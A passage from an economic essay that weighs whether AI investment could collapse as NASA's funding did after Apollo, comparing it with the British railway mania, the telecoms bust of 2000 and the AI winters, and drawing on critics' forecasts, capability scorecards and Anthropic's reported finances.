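Marcus has made the case against present returns since August 2023 and restates it in *The great Generative AI unraveling* (2026). He argues that the labs all use similar techniques and train on similar data, so none can build a technical advantage that rivals cannot copy. They therefore compete on price, and profits stay small. Meanwhile, costs keep rising. Anthropic reportedly spent $10 billion developing its Claude 5.5 models alone.

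In a podcast that the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn reported on in September 2026, Marcus said that no company now keeps a lead for more than two weeks, and that the price of a token, the unit of text labs charge for, had fallen by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 in two or three years. Lower prices help customers but may not help the companies selling the tokens.

This reasoning is why Marcus called the spending the "greatest capital misallocation in history". Moneywise's *Silicon Valley’s AI spending is the ‘greatest capital misallocation in history’* reports his remark beside company results that are in tension with it. In the spring of 2026 Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta all beat Wall Street's expectations, with revenue growing by 10 percent or more. Marcus objects to betting the money on the present version of AI. In a *Financial Times* article that Ma (2026) summarises in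 *Hyperscalers could end up resembling airlines*, he allowed that a reliable, efficient and safe form might well justify the spending.

Both critics also expected the technology to disappoint, and their record on this is poor. Zitron told Bateman in November 2025 that the models were no longer improving and would stay much as they were, but they improved a great deal over the following year. In *Bursting Bubbles*, Zitron (2026) accepts that language models are now a dangerous new tool for ordinary cybercriminals, but still argues that the industry overstates what the models can do.

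Marcus's argument about moats holds up better against this. If every lab's models improve at about the same rate, customers get better products, but no lab gains the power to raise its prices.

### The race, competing claims, the public and the hardware

The economist Servaas Storm argued in a 2025 working paper for INET that the United States bet on AGI because it thought it had to win the race with China, and that the bet was failing. Apollo shows how much a race can increase spending. Dreier (2026), in *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo*, puts the projected cost of Artemis, NASA's current programme to return people to the Moon, at about $105 billion from 2017 to a landing planned for 2028. That is little more than a third of what Apollo cost up to its first landing. Dreier writes that the country "funded Apollo like a race it had to win".

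The Soviet Union had fallen behind in the space race by 1969, which helped to end Apollo's funding. The United States does not yet have such a lead in AI, as Ma reports that Chinese AI companies are quickly closing the gap with American ones. Even if it did, the response of governments would not settle what happens to AI investment, because companies are paying for most of the buildout.

The companies are also racing each other, and that race may be the closer parallel to the space race. Each hyperscaler spends partly because the others do. If Meta or Microsoft cut its budget sharply and its share price rose, managers elsewhere would lose one of their best reasons for spending, even if no rival had fallen behind.

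Johnson had a war and a deficit to pay for. Technology companies instead face pressure from shareholders and lenders, and from the rising price of what they buy. Moneywise reports that Meta's shares fell 7 percent in the spring of 2026 after its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the company would have to spend billions more on AI. Zuckerberg blamed most of the increase on components, above all memory chips, whose price had already risen by half that year. Inflation similarly eroded NASA's budget after 1971. In *AI Is Getting Way Too Expensive*, Zitron expects rising costs to force cloud companies to charge more for compute, and argues that the only two customers large enough to buy it cannot pay.

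Short seller Jim Chanos said in the podcast conversation with Marcus that, by his calculation, the hyperscalers' return on each new dollar invested peaked in 2024. If the decline continues, he expects the return to fall below even the best-placed company's cost of capital by mid-2027. However, no hyperscaler has a competing expense comparable to the Vietnam War, and the managers who would have to make the cuts still regard AI as their top spending priority.

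The parallel with Apollo is loosest on public opinion. In *Could generative AI turn out to be the tech industry’s Vietnam?*, Marcus compares AI spending to the Vietnam War, which cost about a trillion of today's dollars and went on for years after the evidence had turned against it, and asks whether a public backlash could change AI's course. Marcus later argued that the American midterm elections of November 2026 had ended Washington's lenient treatment of AI companies.

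Voters can deny the AI industry government help. When OpenAI floated a government backstop for data centre financing, widespread outcry soon led the company to withdraw the idea. But voters do not set Alphabet's capital spending, and a private company, unlike NASA, can keep building despite considerable public dislike.

Lastly, nobody else wanted the Saturn V. Zitron expects AI data centres to lack other customers too, and estimates that those other than OpenAI and Anthropic want only about $22 billion of AI compute a year. This is his own rough estimate, and it appears to count only rented compute, which would leave out the chips that Google and Meta run for their own products. Marcus adds that most chips lose their value as better ones appear, so a glut of them would not stay useful for decades the way surplus railway capacity did.

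### A crash or a lasting fall

Several writers use Apollo only to show how large AI investment is. TechRadar's *The AI boom is now consuming more money than Apollo* reports that investors have put nearly $1.6 trillion into AI since 2013, five or six times its estimate of Apollo's cost ($250 billion to $300 billion). This compares more than a decade of investment in a whole industry with a single programme. It is also not evidence about whether the investment will continue, and TechRadar notes that the total does not necessarily mean the boom will collapse. The size does matter in one respect, because very few companies in the world could replace a hyperscaler that stopped spending, just as nobody could replace Congress.

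Marcus predicts a crash, and by mid-November 2026 thought it had begun. Over six months, Nvidia's shares had fallen by 29 percent, Oracle's by 35 percent and CoreWeave's by 54 percent. Marcus wrote in *Game over, man?* (2026) that it "pretty much looks like game over for the current AI bubble", partly because Jensen Huang had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive and Huang's stand-in, Colette Kress, would stop lending to and investing in Nvidia's own customers. Nvidia's board reinstated Huang a week later (NPR, *Trump claims credit as Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia*, 2026).

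Marcus admits he expected valuations to fall much sooner. These figures are also all share prices, and a share price can halve while a company goes on building. The airline comparison doesn't imply a collapse either, because airlines earn thin margins and sometimes need rescuing, but they keep flying and buying aircraft.

Zitron predicts a market correction that "likely dwarfs the Dot Com Bubble", the technology crash in which the Nasdaq 100 share index lost 77 percent of its value, but does not expect the hyperscalers, Nvidia or Broadcom to go bankrupt. Of the two critics, Zitron comes closer to forecasting a lasting fall, because if customers could never afford the compute, nobody would have a reason to build it again. Zitron also mocks the common view that a bubble will leave winners behind, but does not forecast how long spending would stay down. When Bateman suggested that enough money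 and will might produce breakthroughs, as in the space race, Zitron rejected the comparison because the space race was a long time ago, the government had paid for it, and it had cost far less.

The blog post is therefore the only one of these arguments that forecasts an end to frontier AI on its present scale, and it is only a few paragraphs long. An Apollo-style collapse would require both a crash and a reason for investment not to recover. The critics give detailed reasons to expect a crash. The best available reason to think investment would not recover is that investors would stop believing in AGI, as Washington stopped caring about the Moon, and would not fund it again after losing money on it.

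### Apollo or ARPANET

During the Apollo years, the United States government also funded ARPANET, a forerunner of the internet, through a Defense Department research agency. ARPANET's first four sites went live in late 1969, a few months after Apollo 11 landed, and it had about 30 by 1972, the year of the last Moon landing. By the final flight of Apollo hardware in 1975, ARPANET had received less than a thousandth as much money as Apollo.

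Apollo had a fixed goal and a deadline, and NASA spent whatever it took to extend known technology to meet them. The program brought no direct economic return, and it had little left to do once astronauts had landed on the Moon and returned. ARPANET's builders justified it as a way to log in to distant computers, but people came to want it for email, which the builders had not planned around. Because ARPANET had no goal to complete, it kept growing as long as people found it useful.

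The use of AI resembles that of ARPANET. Each version builds on the last, and hundreds of millions of people have taken it up, often for purposes its makers did not plan, as when Bateman used ChatGPT to decide whether to file a joint tax return. But investors are funding it more like Apollo, putting huge sums into specialised hardware ahead of the demand that is supposed to justify it. ARPANET's sponsors spent so little that they could afford to wait and see what people did with it.

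Figures that Zitron gave Bateman suggest that a large part of OpenAI's spending in 2025 went on training new models. Investors could stop funding that part and leave the existing models running. Training reportedly cost $6.7 billion in the first half of the year, or about $1.1 billion a month. Inference, which means running finished models for users, cost $12.4 billion over the 21 months to September 2025, an average of about $0.6 billion a month. Inference was probably growing, so its monthly cost in 2025 was probably higher than that average and closer to the cost of training.

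The blog post addresses this reply. Somebody would still have to pay to run the old models, and the models would slowly go out of date. For example, a programmer using one would be stuck with whichever version of a programming language it had learned.

The Apollo comparison is weakest because AI has no clear goal whose achievement would end the spending. Saturn V production stopped when no approved mission needed another rocket, but AI companies always have another model to train, and they do not agree on what reaching the goal would mean. Zitron recounts that OpenAI's chief research officer put the company 80 percent of the way to AGI, and that a few days later a colleague said the AGI era had begun, with this model, the last one or the next. Huang announced that AGI had arrived and, in the same message, that 400,000 more chips were coming next, so declaring the goal met did not reduce the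 order. Chips also age, so a company that wants to keep its capacity up to date must keep buying them.

But having a fixed goal also protected Apollo's funding. When Congress cut the rest of NASA's work in the late 1960s, it largely spared the Moon landing because the government had promised one and was close to achieving it. AI investors have no similar promise or nearly completed goal to keep them paying if they lose confidence.

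## The case that paying customers make AI different

NASA could not sell Moon landings, so its income fell when politicians lost interest in the programme. AI companies sell subscriptions to the public and charge businesses for using their models, and more than a billion people use AI products. If investors lost their enthusiasm, a law firm that drafts contracts with an AI model would still have contracts to draft, and would probably keep paying for the service whether or not it believed in AGI or wanted to beat China.

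NASA's history gives this view some support. Its satellite launches for outside users held up better in the 1970s than most of its work, and those users needed satellites regardless of interest in the Moon.

To prevent a collapse, though, customers would have to support at least about $290 billion a year of American AI investment, half of Goldman Sachs's figure for 2026. Their payments also have to cover salaries and electricity before they can fund new data centres.

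Some of the labs' customers also depend on investors. If venture funds stopped investing, the start-ups that Zitron describes could no longer pay the labs, and the labs would lose part of their income at the same time. Larger customers, such as the major banks, pay from their own earnings. The case therefore depends less on what customers pay now than on whether they will pay much more, and whether the funders will wait until they do.

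### Forecasts that were too low

AI progressed faster than most forecasters expected over the 18 months to October 2026, according to the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. People who predict a bust often assume the opposite, that expectations have run ahead of the technology. Todd compared published predictions with what had happened. Some came from Todd's own March 2025 article on whether AGI would arrive by 2030. Others came from LEAP, a forecasting panel that Todd joined that August and whose forecasts can be compared with those of AI experts, the public and superforecasters, the people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events. Todd also used a survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, statements by the heads of AI companies, and *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI advances unusually fast.

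| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task, in human working time, that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours in April 2026 |
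| Share of work tasks that people do with AI help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Superforecasters and the public made the least accurate forecasts. AI experts did better but still underestimated the pace of progress. Company leaders were the only group that was mostly too optimistic, though only slightly. Todd reckons that anyone who assumed their six-month promises would take six to 18 months would have done well. Three of Todd's own five formal forecasts were within the stated range, and the other two greatly underestimated the pace.

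These misses are related. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress that had begun in 2024 would last, and Todd often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. When the new trend held, several forecasts failed together. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three of four measures and linked it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

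Other forecasters did better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviewed a survey whose median forecast for FrontierMath was 40 percent by the end of 2025, and the actual score was 40.7 percent. That forecast was higher than the score Todd predicted for a year later. The survey's one large miss was on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, where the median was 20 points too low. The record is therefore good evidence that progress did not slow down, but weaker evidence that forecasters will keep guessing too low.

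Todd's scorecard is also mostly about what AI can do. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. The company leaders who decide how much to spend were the group that leaned optimistic. A forecast that is off by a year is only slightly wrong, but a product that arrives a year late can cause serious problems for a lab with compute payments due on fixed dates.

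Revenue is the one forecast on which Todd may have been too optimistic. Todd's median forecast for frontier companies was $225 billion by the end of 2026, more than double what OpenAI and Anthropic were earning in July. Even so, revenue has exceeded a forecast that many people thought extreme. *AI 2027* forecast that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined $100 billion a year is about a third of the $290 billion a year needed to keep American AI investment from halving, even before subtracting their own costs.

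### Models that speed up their own development

Customers have more reason to stay if the product keeps improving, and AI now does some of the work of improving itself. The most detailed evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a research group that tests what AI models can do, had access to some of Anthropic's internal data for eleven weeks and interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

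The public part of the estimate rests on an index that combines many benchmark scores into one number. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that adding Anthropic's latest internal models raised the figure from about 1.7 to 1.9 times the old rate. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. The figure falls to 1.4 when the index includes other labs' models. METR suggested that either the index understated Anthropic's earlier models or Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026).

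METR tentatively credited AI with about 80 percent of the current speed-up. Outsiders cannot check that share because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers. Two weeks later, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the AI research abilities of publicly available models were also still rising quickly and were getting harder to measure.

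If AI progress has doubled, each researcher must have sped up by much more than that, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. A model's ability depends on its training compute and the lab's methods. If training compute keeps growing at its old pace, methods have to improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Improving methods takes both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and the compute for experiments stays the same, methods improve only with the square root of labour, so a two- to threefold gain needs four to nine times as much labour. Researchers also use up the easy ideas sooner at the faster pace, which brings Cotra's guess to about ten times. Anthropic staff informally put their own speed-up at about twelve times.

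A second lab, OpenAI, estimates in *Research acceleration* (2026) that in October 2026 its AI agents completed 46 percent of the research tasks that staff gave them and that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) notes that the agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed 75 percent of the time at complex code for inference.

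This help uses a lot of compute. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, and the heaviest users $23,000. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that money explains more of Anthropic's speed-up than METR's 80 percent implies. When a lab's researchers become more productive, the lab has a strong reason to buy more compute for their experiments. Once that extra compute is counted separately, AI's share of the speed-up falls below half.

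Tadepalli models software progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45. By that formula, a lab that halved its research compute but kept its labour would make software progress about 27 percent more slowly. The true loss would be larger because AI labour also runs on compute, and halving both inputs would halve the pace. A bust would therefore slow the improvement that might win customers back, but probably would not stop it. On a rough reading, Anthropic could lose half its present speed and still make progress about as fast as it did in early 2025.

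Better models do not necessarily bring in more money if competition passes the gains to customers as lower prices, as Marcus argues. CFG's *Beyond the AI hype*, an older explainer from a European think tank, quotes an OpenAI manager's estimate that model prices fell 99 percent in 18 months, a drop that took solar power almost 40 years. At a hundredth of the price, customers must buy 100 times as much to keep revenue level. Todd concedes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that competition from open-source models, which anyone can download and run, tends to push prices below what the product is worth to its users.

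So far, customers have bought enough to more than make up for it. Todd calculates that frontier companies' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing eightfold a year in early 2026. CFG also found that cloud providers were reporting more demand than they could serve. Much of the recent growth came from Anthropic, which was growing about tenfold a year while OpenAI grew three- or fourfold. Todd leaves open whether Anthropic can keep up that pace once it earns most of the total revenue.

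Companies may also hand work over to AI more slowly than the models become able to do it. In May 2026 an Anthropic model set a record for the longest task an AI could handle alone. Pethokoukis (2026) argued in *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* that the record alone would not persuade American companies to rely on AI.

### Investors who might stay

The argument so far assumes that someone keeps paying while revenue catches up. Anton Leicht's *Bubble Politics*, an essay written soon after OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, gives reasons to think the most important funders would. Leicht accepts that there may be a bubble, but thinks there is something real beneath it. Some investors have strategic reasons to spend, and others have followed the excitement.

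Investors have made many bets on AI that cannot all pay off. If a few countries come to run AI models for the whole world, the data centres that other governments want for their own use will lose value. If the labs keep most of the revenue from AI, companies that build products on the labs' models will suffer, and if those companies keep most of it, the labs will suffer. As it becomes clearer which future is coming, investors who bet on the others will sell, and nervous investors may follow.

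Leicht expects the big labs to survive a bust because they depend least on any one AI future. Many of their staff are "missionaries not mercenaries", and investors had already committed most of the money for the next few years of compute. The labs' valuations would fall, and compute and talent would be harder to get, but progress would continue. Leicht also thinks it plausible that no bust comes, because money leaving one part of AI could quickly move to another. Leicht worries more about the credibility of AI policy than about the labs.

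Leicht's claim is about progress, though, and progress can continue on much less money. Apollo 11 reached the Moon in the middle of NASA's cuts, and frontier AI could likewise keep its core through a collapse in investment. A defender of Leicht's claim would answer that a lab that keeps improving its models will find new customers and spending will then recover, making the fall a correction. NASA could not have recovered this way because it had no customers for a better Saturn V.

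Compute commitments don't guarantee spending. They oblige a lab to pay but don't give it the money, and Anthropic can cancel about half of what it has promised. Commitments for the next few years might carry the labs through a short slump, but they are weak evidence about spending in the 2030s.

The hyperscalers are a stronger support for AI investment, because most of their money comes from customers who pay for advertising, software and ordinary cloud services. Those earnings covered their capital spending in 2025, so even without outside lenders they could pay for roughly half of what they were projected to spend in 2026. But they don't have to, and shareholders can punish a spending plan they dislike, as Meta's did in the spring of 2026.

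At some companies, shareholders cannot block AI spending. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, so other investors can sell their shares but cannot overrule him. This protects the spending only while Meta can pay for it from its own earnings, because lenders can still refuse to lend.

Even committed people may not want to spend as fast as possible. In September 2026 OpenAI described how AI was accelerating its research. At the same time its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned of growing dangers and called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules (Kahn 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). If the labs took that advice, their spending on new models could fall while their customers were still paying.

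## The case that railways, telecoms and past AI winters are closer parallels

An industry with paying customers can keep running even if its investors lose money. Some observers therefore expect AI to crash financially without collapsing as post-Apollo space funding did. Parekh, for example, compares the buildout with the American railways and expects developers to finish it, but more slowly and with more careful financing. Shareholders and lenders could lose a great deal while the data centres stayed in use, as happened with railway track and fibre-optic cable.

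The British railways of the 1840s and American telecoms around 2000 both fit this account on use but not on spending. In both cases yearly investment fell by half or more and was still well below its peak a decade later, so it collapsed in the same sense as NASA's funding did.

### The size of the earlier booms

Published estimates of American railway investment range from about 2 to 6 percent of GDP, mostly because they measure different things. Van Nieuwerburgh gives 2.4 percent, an average over 1865 to 1890 that includes slumps as well as booms. Tunguz, a venture investor, gives 6 percent for 1870 alone. *Intelligent infrastructure*, from the asset manager Robeco, also gives 6 percent but puts the peak in the 1880s, so the high figure is uncertain even for a single year. Ahamed (2026), a historian of finance, puts the 1870s boom at 2 to 3 percent. Vanguard, an investment company, counts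 only the rise in the railways' share of GDP after the boom's first year, about 1.3 percentage points.

Telecoms figures vary for the same reason. Van Nieuwerburgh's average for 1996 to 2003 is 0.8 percent, and Tunguz's figure for 2000 alone is 1.2 percent.

Comparisons with AI often mix peak-year figures with averages. Parekh's chart labels 2.2 percent as the railways' peak, but the 3.6 percent beside it for AI is Van Nieuwerburgh's eight-year average, so the railway figure is probably an average too. Comparing two averages can also mislead, because the AI average covers eight years of planned construction with no bust, while the railway average covers 25 years, including the financial panic of 1873. For single years, Goldman Sachs's 1.8 percent for AI in 2026 is 1.5 times the telecoms figure for 2000 and less than a third of the highest railway estimate.

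### British railways after 1845

The British boom was larger still, and it is well documented year by year. *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (Odlyzko, 2010) compiles modern estimates of investment, mileage and revenue from 1830 to 1860. Private individuals supplied practically all the money. Railway companies needed Parliament's permission to force landowners to sell, and as enthusiasm grew, Parliament approved 91 miles in 1843, 805 in 1844, 2,700 in 1845 and 4,538 in 1846.

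British railway share prices peaked in autumn 1845, but construction spending peaked two years later at £43.9 million, which was 7.3 percent of GDP and half of all investment in the country. From 1845 to 1850, railway spending equaled about 27 percent of one year's GDP. The AI pipeline Van Nieuwerburgh describes would equal about 29 percent of one year's GDP, spread over eight years, if developers built all of it.

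Railway building continued after share prices fell, partly because shareholders had bought on instalments and still owed the rest, as the website *Railway Mania* explains. Companies had also spent so much that finishing a line with a poor return looked better than abandoning it. AI share prices could likewise fall a year or two before any drop in construction.

Railway investment then fell to £13.1 million in 1850 and £9.0 million in 1856, 70 and 79 percent below the peak. Adjusted for prices, the fall to 1856 was 76 percent on Odlyzko's consumer index and 83 percent on his wholesale index. Spending stayed near £10 million a year until 1860. By comparison, NASA's appropriation fell 59 percent in its worst decade.

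Railway revenue rose from £8.4 million in 1847 to £22.0 million in 1856, while investment fell by about four-fifths. This precedent suggests that AI's customers may not prevent a collapse by themselves. The railways had a growing number of customers, but they did not pay enough to justify more track. In 1850 revenue came to 5.2 percent of the £246 million that investors had put in, before the companies had paid for wages or coal, whereas investors had hoped for profits of 10 percent.

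Revenue per mile gives a rough idea of how much track was underused. It fell 27 percent, from £2,499 in 1845 to £1,833 in 1848, and did not pass its 1845 level until 1856. Passengers brought in nearly two-thirds of revenue in 1845, but as traffic caught up, goods overtook them in 1852.

Railway shareholders did badly. Odlyzko quotes the novelist Charlotte Brontë, whose shares in one northern line had started at £50, risen to £120 and fallen to £20 by the end of 1849. The biggest companies lasted, and according to the trade magazine Property Chronicle, firms such as the Great Western built the new lines after 1850, rather than the small companies of the mania. Heavy investment returned nearly 20 years after the peak. Odlyzko finds that a boom in the 1860s put about as much capital into railways as the 1840s had, though the economy was by then much larger.

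Historians disagree about whether railway investors were irrational. Odlyzko argues that anyone could have worked out from public figures that demand would fall short. Campbell finds that dividends, growth and risk explain the differences between share prices in every week of the period, for both railways and other companies, and concludes that there was no bubble. If Campbell is right, a bust can happen even when shares are reasonably priced.

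An earlier British railway boom, in the 1830s, turned out better. Railway investment rose from £1.1 million in 1834 to £11.0 million in 1839, fell by 56 percent to £4.8 million in 1843, and was above its old peak by 1845. Odlyzko's *This time is different* (2010) describes this as a wildly speculative boom that nevertheless made money for its investors. The fall was close to a correction, although investment took six years to recover. Odlyzko traces the delusions of the 1840s to this experience, which taught people to distrust warnings because the doubters had been wrong. Similarly, AI sceptics' poor record of forecasting the technology is weak evidence that they are wrong about the finances.

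### American telecoms after 2000

In the telecoms boom, companies borrowed to lay fibre-optic cable because they expected internet traffic to multiply. Couper, Hejkal and Wolman (2003), in *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications*, date the boom from 1997 and the bust from 2000, and attribute both to changes in technology and regulation. One difference from AI is that no comparable change in the law set off the data centre boom.

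Capital spending by listed American telecoms companies rose from $47 billion in 1995 to $121 billion in 2000, according to the World Bank's *Boom, bang, bust in technology investments* (2026). McCarthy, in *What Investment Patterns across Equipment and Industries Tell Us*, thinks part of the last surge probably came from communications companies expecting far too much profit. Companies also repeatedly duplicated each other's networks. Gerena, in *Beyond the Turmoil*, reports that firms in Washington, D.C. laid fibre next to cable that a rival had put down a month earlier, until the mayor suspended the digging.

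In 2002 only 2.7 percent of the fibre was in use. Some of the surplus was deliberate, because digging a trench costs much more than adding spare strands to the cable, but most of it existed because the traffic had not arrived.

Noam (2006) reports that the telecoms industry's capital investment fell by half, its equipment makers collapsed and its research withered. Telecoms companies had run up more than $1 trillion in debt worldwide, and their shares lost $4 trillion. The World Bank counts 23 bankruptcies, ending with WorldCom in 2002, then the largest in American history. PBS's *Boom and Bust* shows an auctioneer in Virginia selling the remaining property of Winstar, an internet provider, lot by lot.

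Investment steadied in 2004 but remained below the level of the boom for a long time. The trade association USTelecom puts American broadband providers' capital spending at about $118 billion in 2000 and about $79 billion in 2020, without adjusting for inflation.

Meanwhile, new owners bought the networks cheaply. Caslon, an Australian analysis firm, cites an OECD estimate that American companies sold international telecoms infrastructure worth more than $30 billion to foreign buyers for $4 billion between 2000 and 2004. It also describes Iridium, a satellite telephone company that spent around $6 billion, launched its service in November 1998 and filed for bankruptcy nine months later. Private investors bought it for $25 million. The satellites still worked, and with the debt gone, a modest number of customers, including the American armed forces, was enough to keep them running. Iridium's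 hardware outlived its first owners because people wanted to make calls on it, whereas the Saturn V had no such users.

Much of the fibre found users in the same way. Google and other internet companies bought or leased unused lines to connect their data centres, and the cables later carried streaming video and cloud computing. Engineers could also raise a cable's capacity by changing the equipment at each end, which worsened the glut at first but kept old cable useful for decades.

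### The AI slump of the 1970s

AI research has had its own busts, known as AI winters. The one in the 1970s looks more like NASA's decline than the railway or telecom busts do, because governments paid for nearly all the work and cut their funding in the same years.

In the 1960s the main American funder of AI research was the Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA). It gave large grants to a few laboratories, chiefly at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon, and left their directors a good deal of freedom. Congress narrowed that freedom in late 1969 with the Mansfield Amendment, which barred the Defense Department from funding research without "a direct and apparent relationship" to a specific military function. Congress softened the wording a year later, but ARPA's managers kept asking for military results.

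Machine translation had already lost most of its funding from American agencies, which had spent about $20 million on it, after a government committee reported in 1966 that it was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation. In 1972 ARPA stopped funding Shakey, a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute that could plan its own movements. ARPA's speech-understanding programme ran from 1971 to 1976 at about $3 million a year. Harpy, a system from Carnegie Mellon, recognised about 1,000 words and met most of the programme's targets, but ARPA did not fund a successor programme.

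Britain's cut followed a single report, published in 1973. The Science Research Council, which funded university science, had asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician known for his work on fluids, to assess AI research. Lighthill accepted that automating industrial tasks and modelling the brain were worthwhile, but found that the work meant to connect the two, especially on robots, had produced little.

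Lighthill's main technical objection was the combinatorial explosion. A program that has ten choices at each step must consider 100 sequences after two steps and a million after six, so a method that solves a toy problem can fail on a real one. The council then cut its support, and AI research in Britain continued at only a few universities, including Edinburgh, Sussex and Essex.

The size of the fall is uncertain because funders generally counted AI as part of computing. Thomas Haigh, a historian of computing, has argued that there was no first AI winter, because the field kept gaining researchers through the 1970s. The cuts hit some laboratories hard, but they may have affected AI as a whole less than popular histories suggest.

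Large-scale AI funding returned in 1983, about ten years after the Lighthill report. The Defense Department began its Strategic Computing programme, which spent about $1 billion over a decade, and Britain began the Alvey programme, with £200 million from the government and £150 million from industry. Both were partly responses to a Japanese plan, launched in 1982, to build a new generation of intelligent computers. Rivalry with Japan helped to restore AI funding, whereas NASA's budget stayed low partly because the space race had ended. The AI revival ended in the late 1980s, when the market for specialised AI computers failed and the Defense Department cut its AI work again.

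Unlike NASA, AI also had more than one funder. When the Defense Department became more demanding, the National Institutes of Health, which funds American medical research, was paying for work at Stanford on programs that advised doctors. That research led to the expert systems that companies bought in the 1980s, which were programs built from specialists' rules. But the field was cheap enough to survive on small grants, because a 1970s laboratory needed only salaries and computer time. The sceptics' figure for developing one recent family of Anthropic models is $10 billion, a cost no medical research agency could take over.

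| | NASA after Apollo | British railways | American telecoms | AI research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payer | Congress, year by year | Private individuals | Shareholders and lenders | Defence and science agencies |
| Trigger | Savings under Johnson, then the end of the race | Returns far below expectations | Traffic and profits far below forecasts | A military-relevance rule and a critical report |
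| Size of fall | 59% in real terms, 1965–75 | 76–83% in real terms, 1847–56 | About half within a few years | Uncertain; several programmes ended |
| Years to recover | Never | Nearly 20 | More than 20 | About 10 |
| What survived | The agency, its launch sites and the shuttle programme | Track, large companies and growing traffic | Cable, satellites and new owners | Researchers, methods and a few laboratories |

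### Chips are not track

The hopeful reading depends on what investors built lasting until customers arrive. British railways took 11 years to earn as much per mile as they had in 1845, and much of the American fibre went unused for about as long. Track and cable were still useful after that long, but chips would not be, because faster ones replace them within a few years. The large cloud companies write off their servers over roughly five or six years.

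Computing equipment makes up about two-thirds of the cost of an AI campus, and the building and its power supply make up the rest. If demand took 11 years to catch up, as it did in Britain, that would be almost twice the useful life of the equipment, and only the building and power supply would be left.

Even that third may not keep its value. A rack of ordinary servers once drew 5 to 10 kilowatts, but a rack of current AI chips can draw more than 100, so many older data centres cannot house them. The data centres being built now may likewise be unable to house the next generation of chips. Van Nieuwerburgh compares lending against chips with lending against aircraft, which airlines lease in much the same way, and warns that chips lose value sooner and less predictably.

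The trained models would last longer because they are files, which do not wear out. Anyone with the right to use them could run them on whatever chips were available, though the models would slowly go out of date.

Durable infrastructure can also become useless, as canals did. Odlyzko gives the example of Scotland's Union Canal, whose promoters expected it to cost about £246,000 and earn £53,000 a year. It cost £449,000, and in the late 1820s it earned less than £16,000. Railways then took much of the canals' traffic. People compare AI with railways and fibre partly because those networks did end up being used, so the choice of examples favours an optimistic conclusion.

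Ahamed, who wrote a book on the American railway boom that ended in the crash of 1873, draws a darker lesson from the same history and is "genuinely frightened" by the AI buildout. The railways survived that crash too, but it was a disaster even for people who had never owned a railway bond.

The short life of chips does favour AI in one way. Track lasted for decades, so once the British railway companies had enough they could almost stop buying, and investment fell by four-fifths while traffic grew. A company that wants to keep its AI capacity has to go on buying chips. Suppose American companies spent Goldman's $581 billion every year for six years, two-thirds of it on equipment that lasted six years. If they then stopped expanding and only replaced what wore out, they would still spend about $390 billion a year. That is a third less than before, well short of the halving that would count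 as a collapse.

The real figure would probably be lower, because newer chips would let companies keep the same computing power for less money. It would also be lower if the companies did not want to keep all the capacity they have built. If they had built twice as much as their customers would pay for, they could leave half of it unreplaced, and spending would fall by well over half, to about $190 billion. A glut of chips would therefore clear much sooner than the glut of fibre did, but spending would recover only to the level that customer demand could support.

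## Can AI revenue cover the spending already promised?

If investors stopped paying ahead of demand, AI spending would fall towards the level that customers' payments could support. Outsiders long had to guess at those payments because the leading labs kept their accounts private. In October 2026 Anthropic published a prospectus, which sets out a company's finances before it sells shares to the public. OpenAI has filed one too, but confidentially, according to the financial data company PitchBook (2026). *Anthropic set to begin trading after pricing its stock at $83* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that OpenAI does not plan to list its shares until 2027, so Anthropic's finances are much easier to judge.

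### Anthropic's revenue and losses

Anthropic's revenue rose from $41 million in 2023 to $386 million in 2024 and $4.6 billion in 2025, according to IANS's *AI firm Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO, reports $16.3 billion half-year revenue* (2026). In the first three months of 2026, the company took in slightly more than in all of 2025.

| Period | Revenue | Operating result | Net loss |
|---|---|---|---|
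| 2025 | $4.6 billion | loss of about $8 billion | $42.0 billion |
| January to March 2026 | $4.7 billion | loss of $1.7 billion | $14.4 billion |
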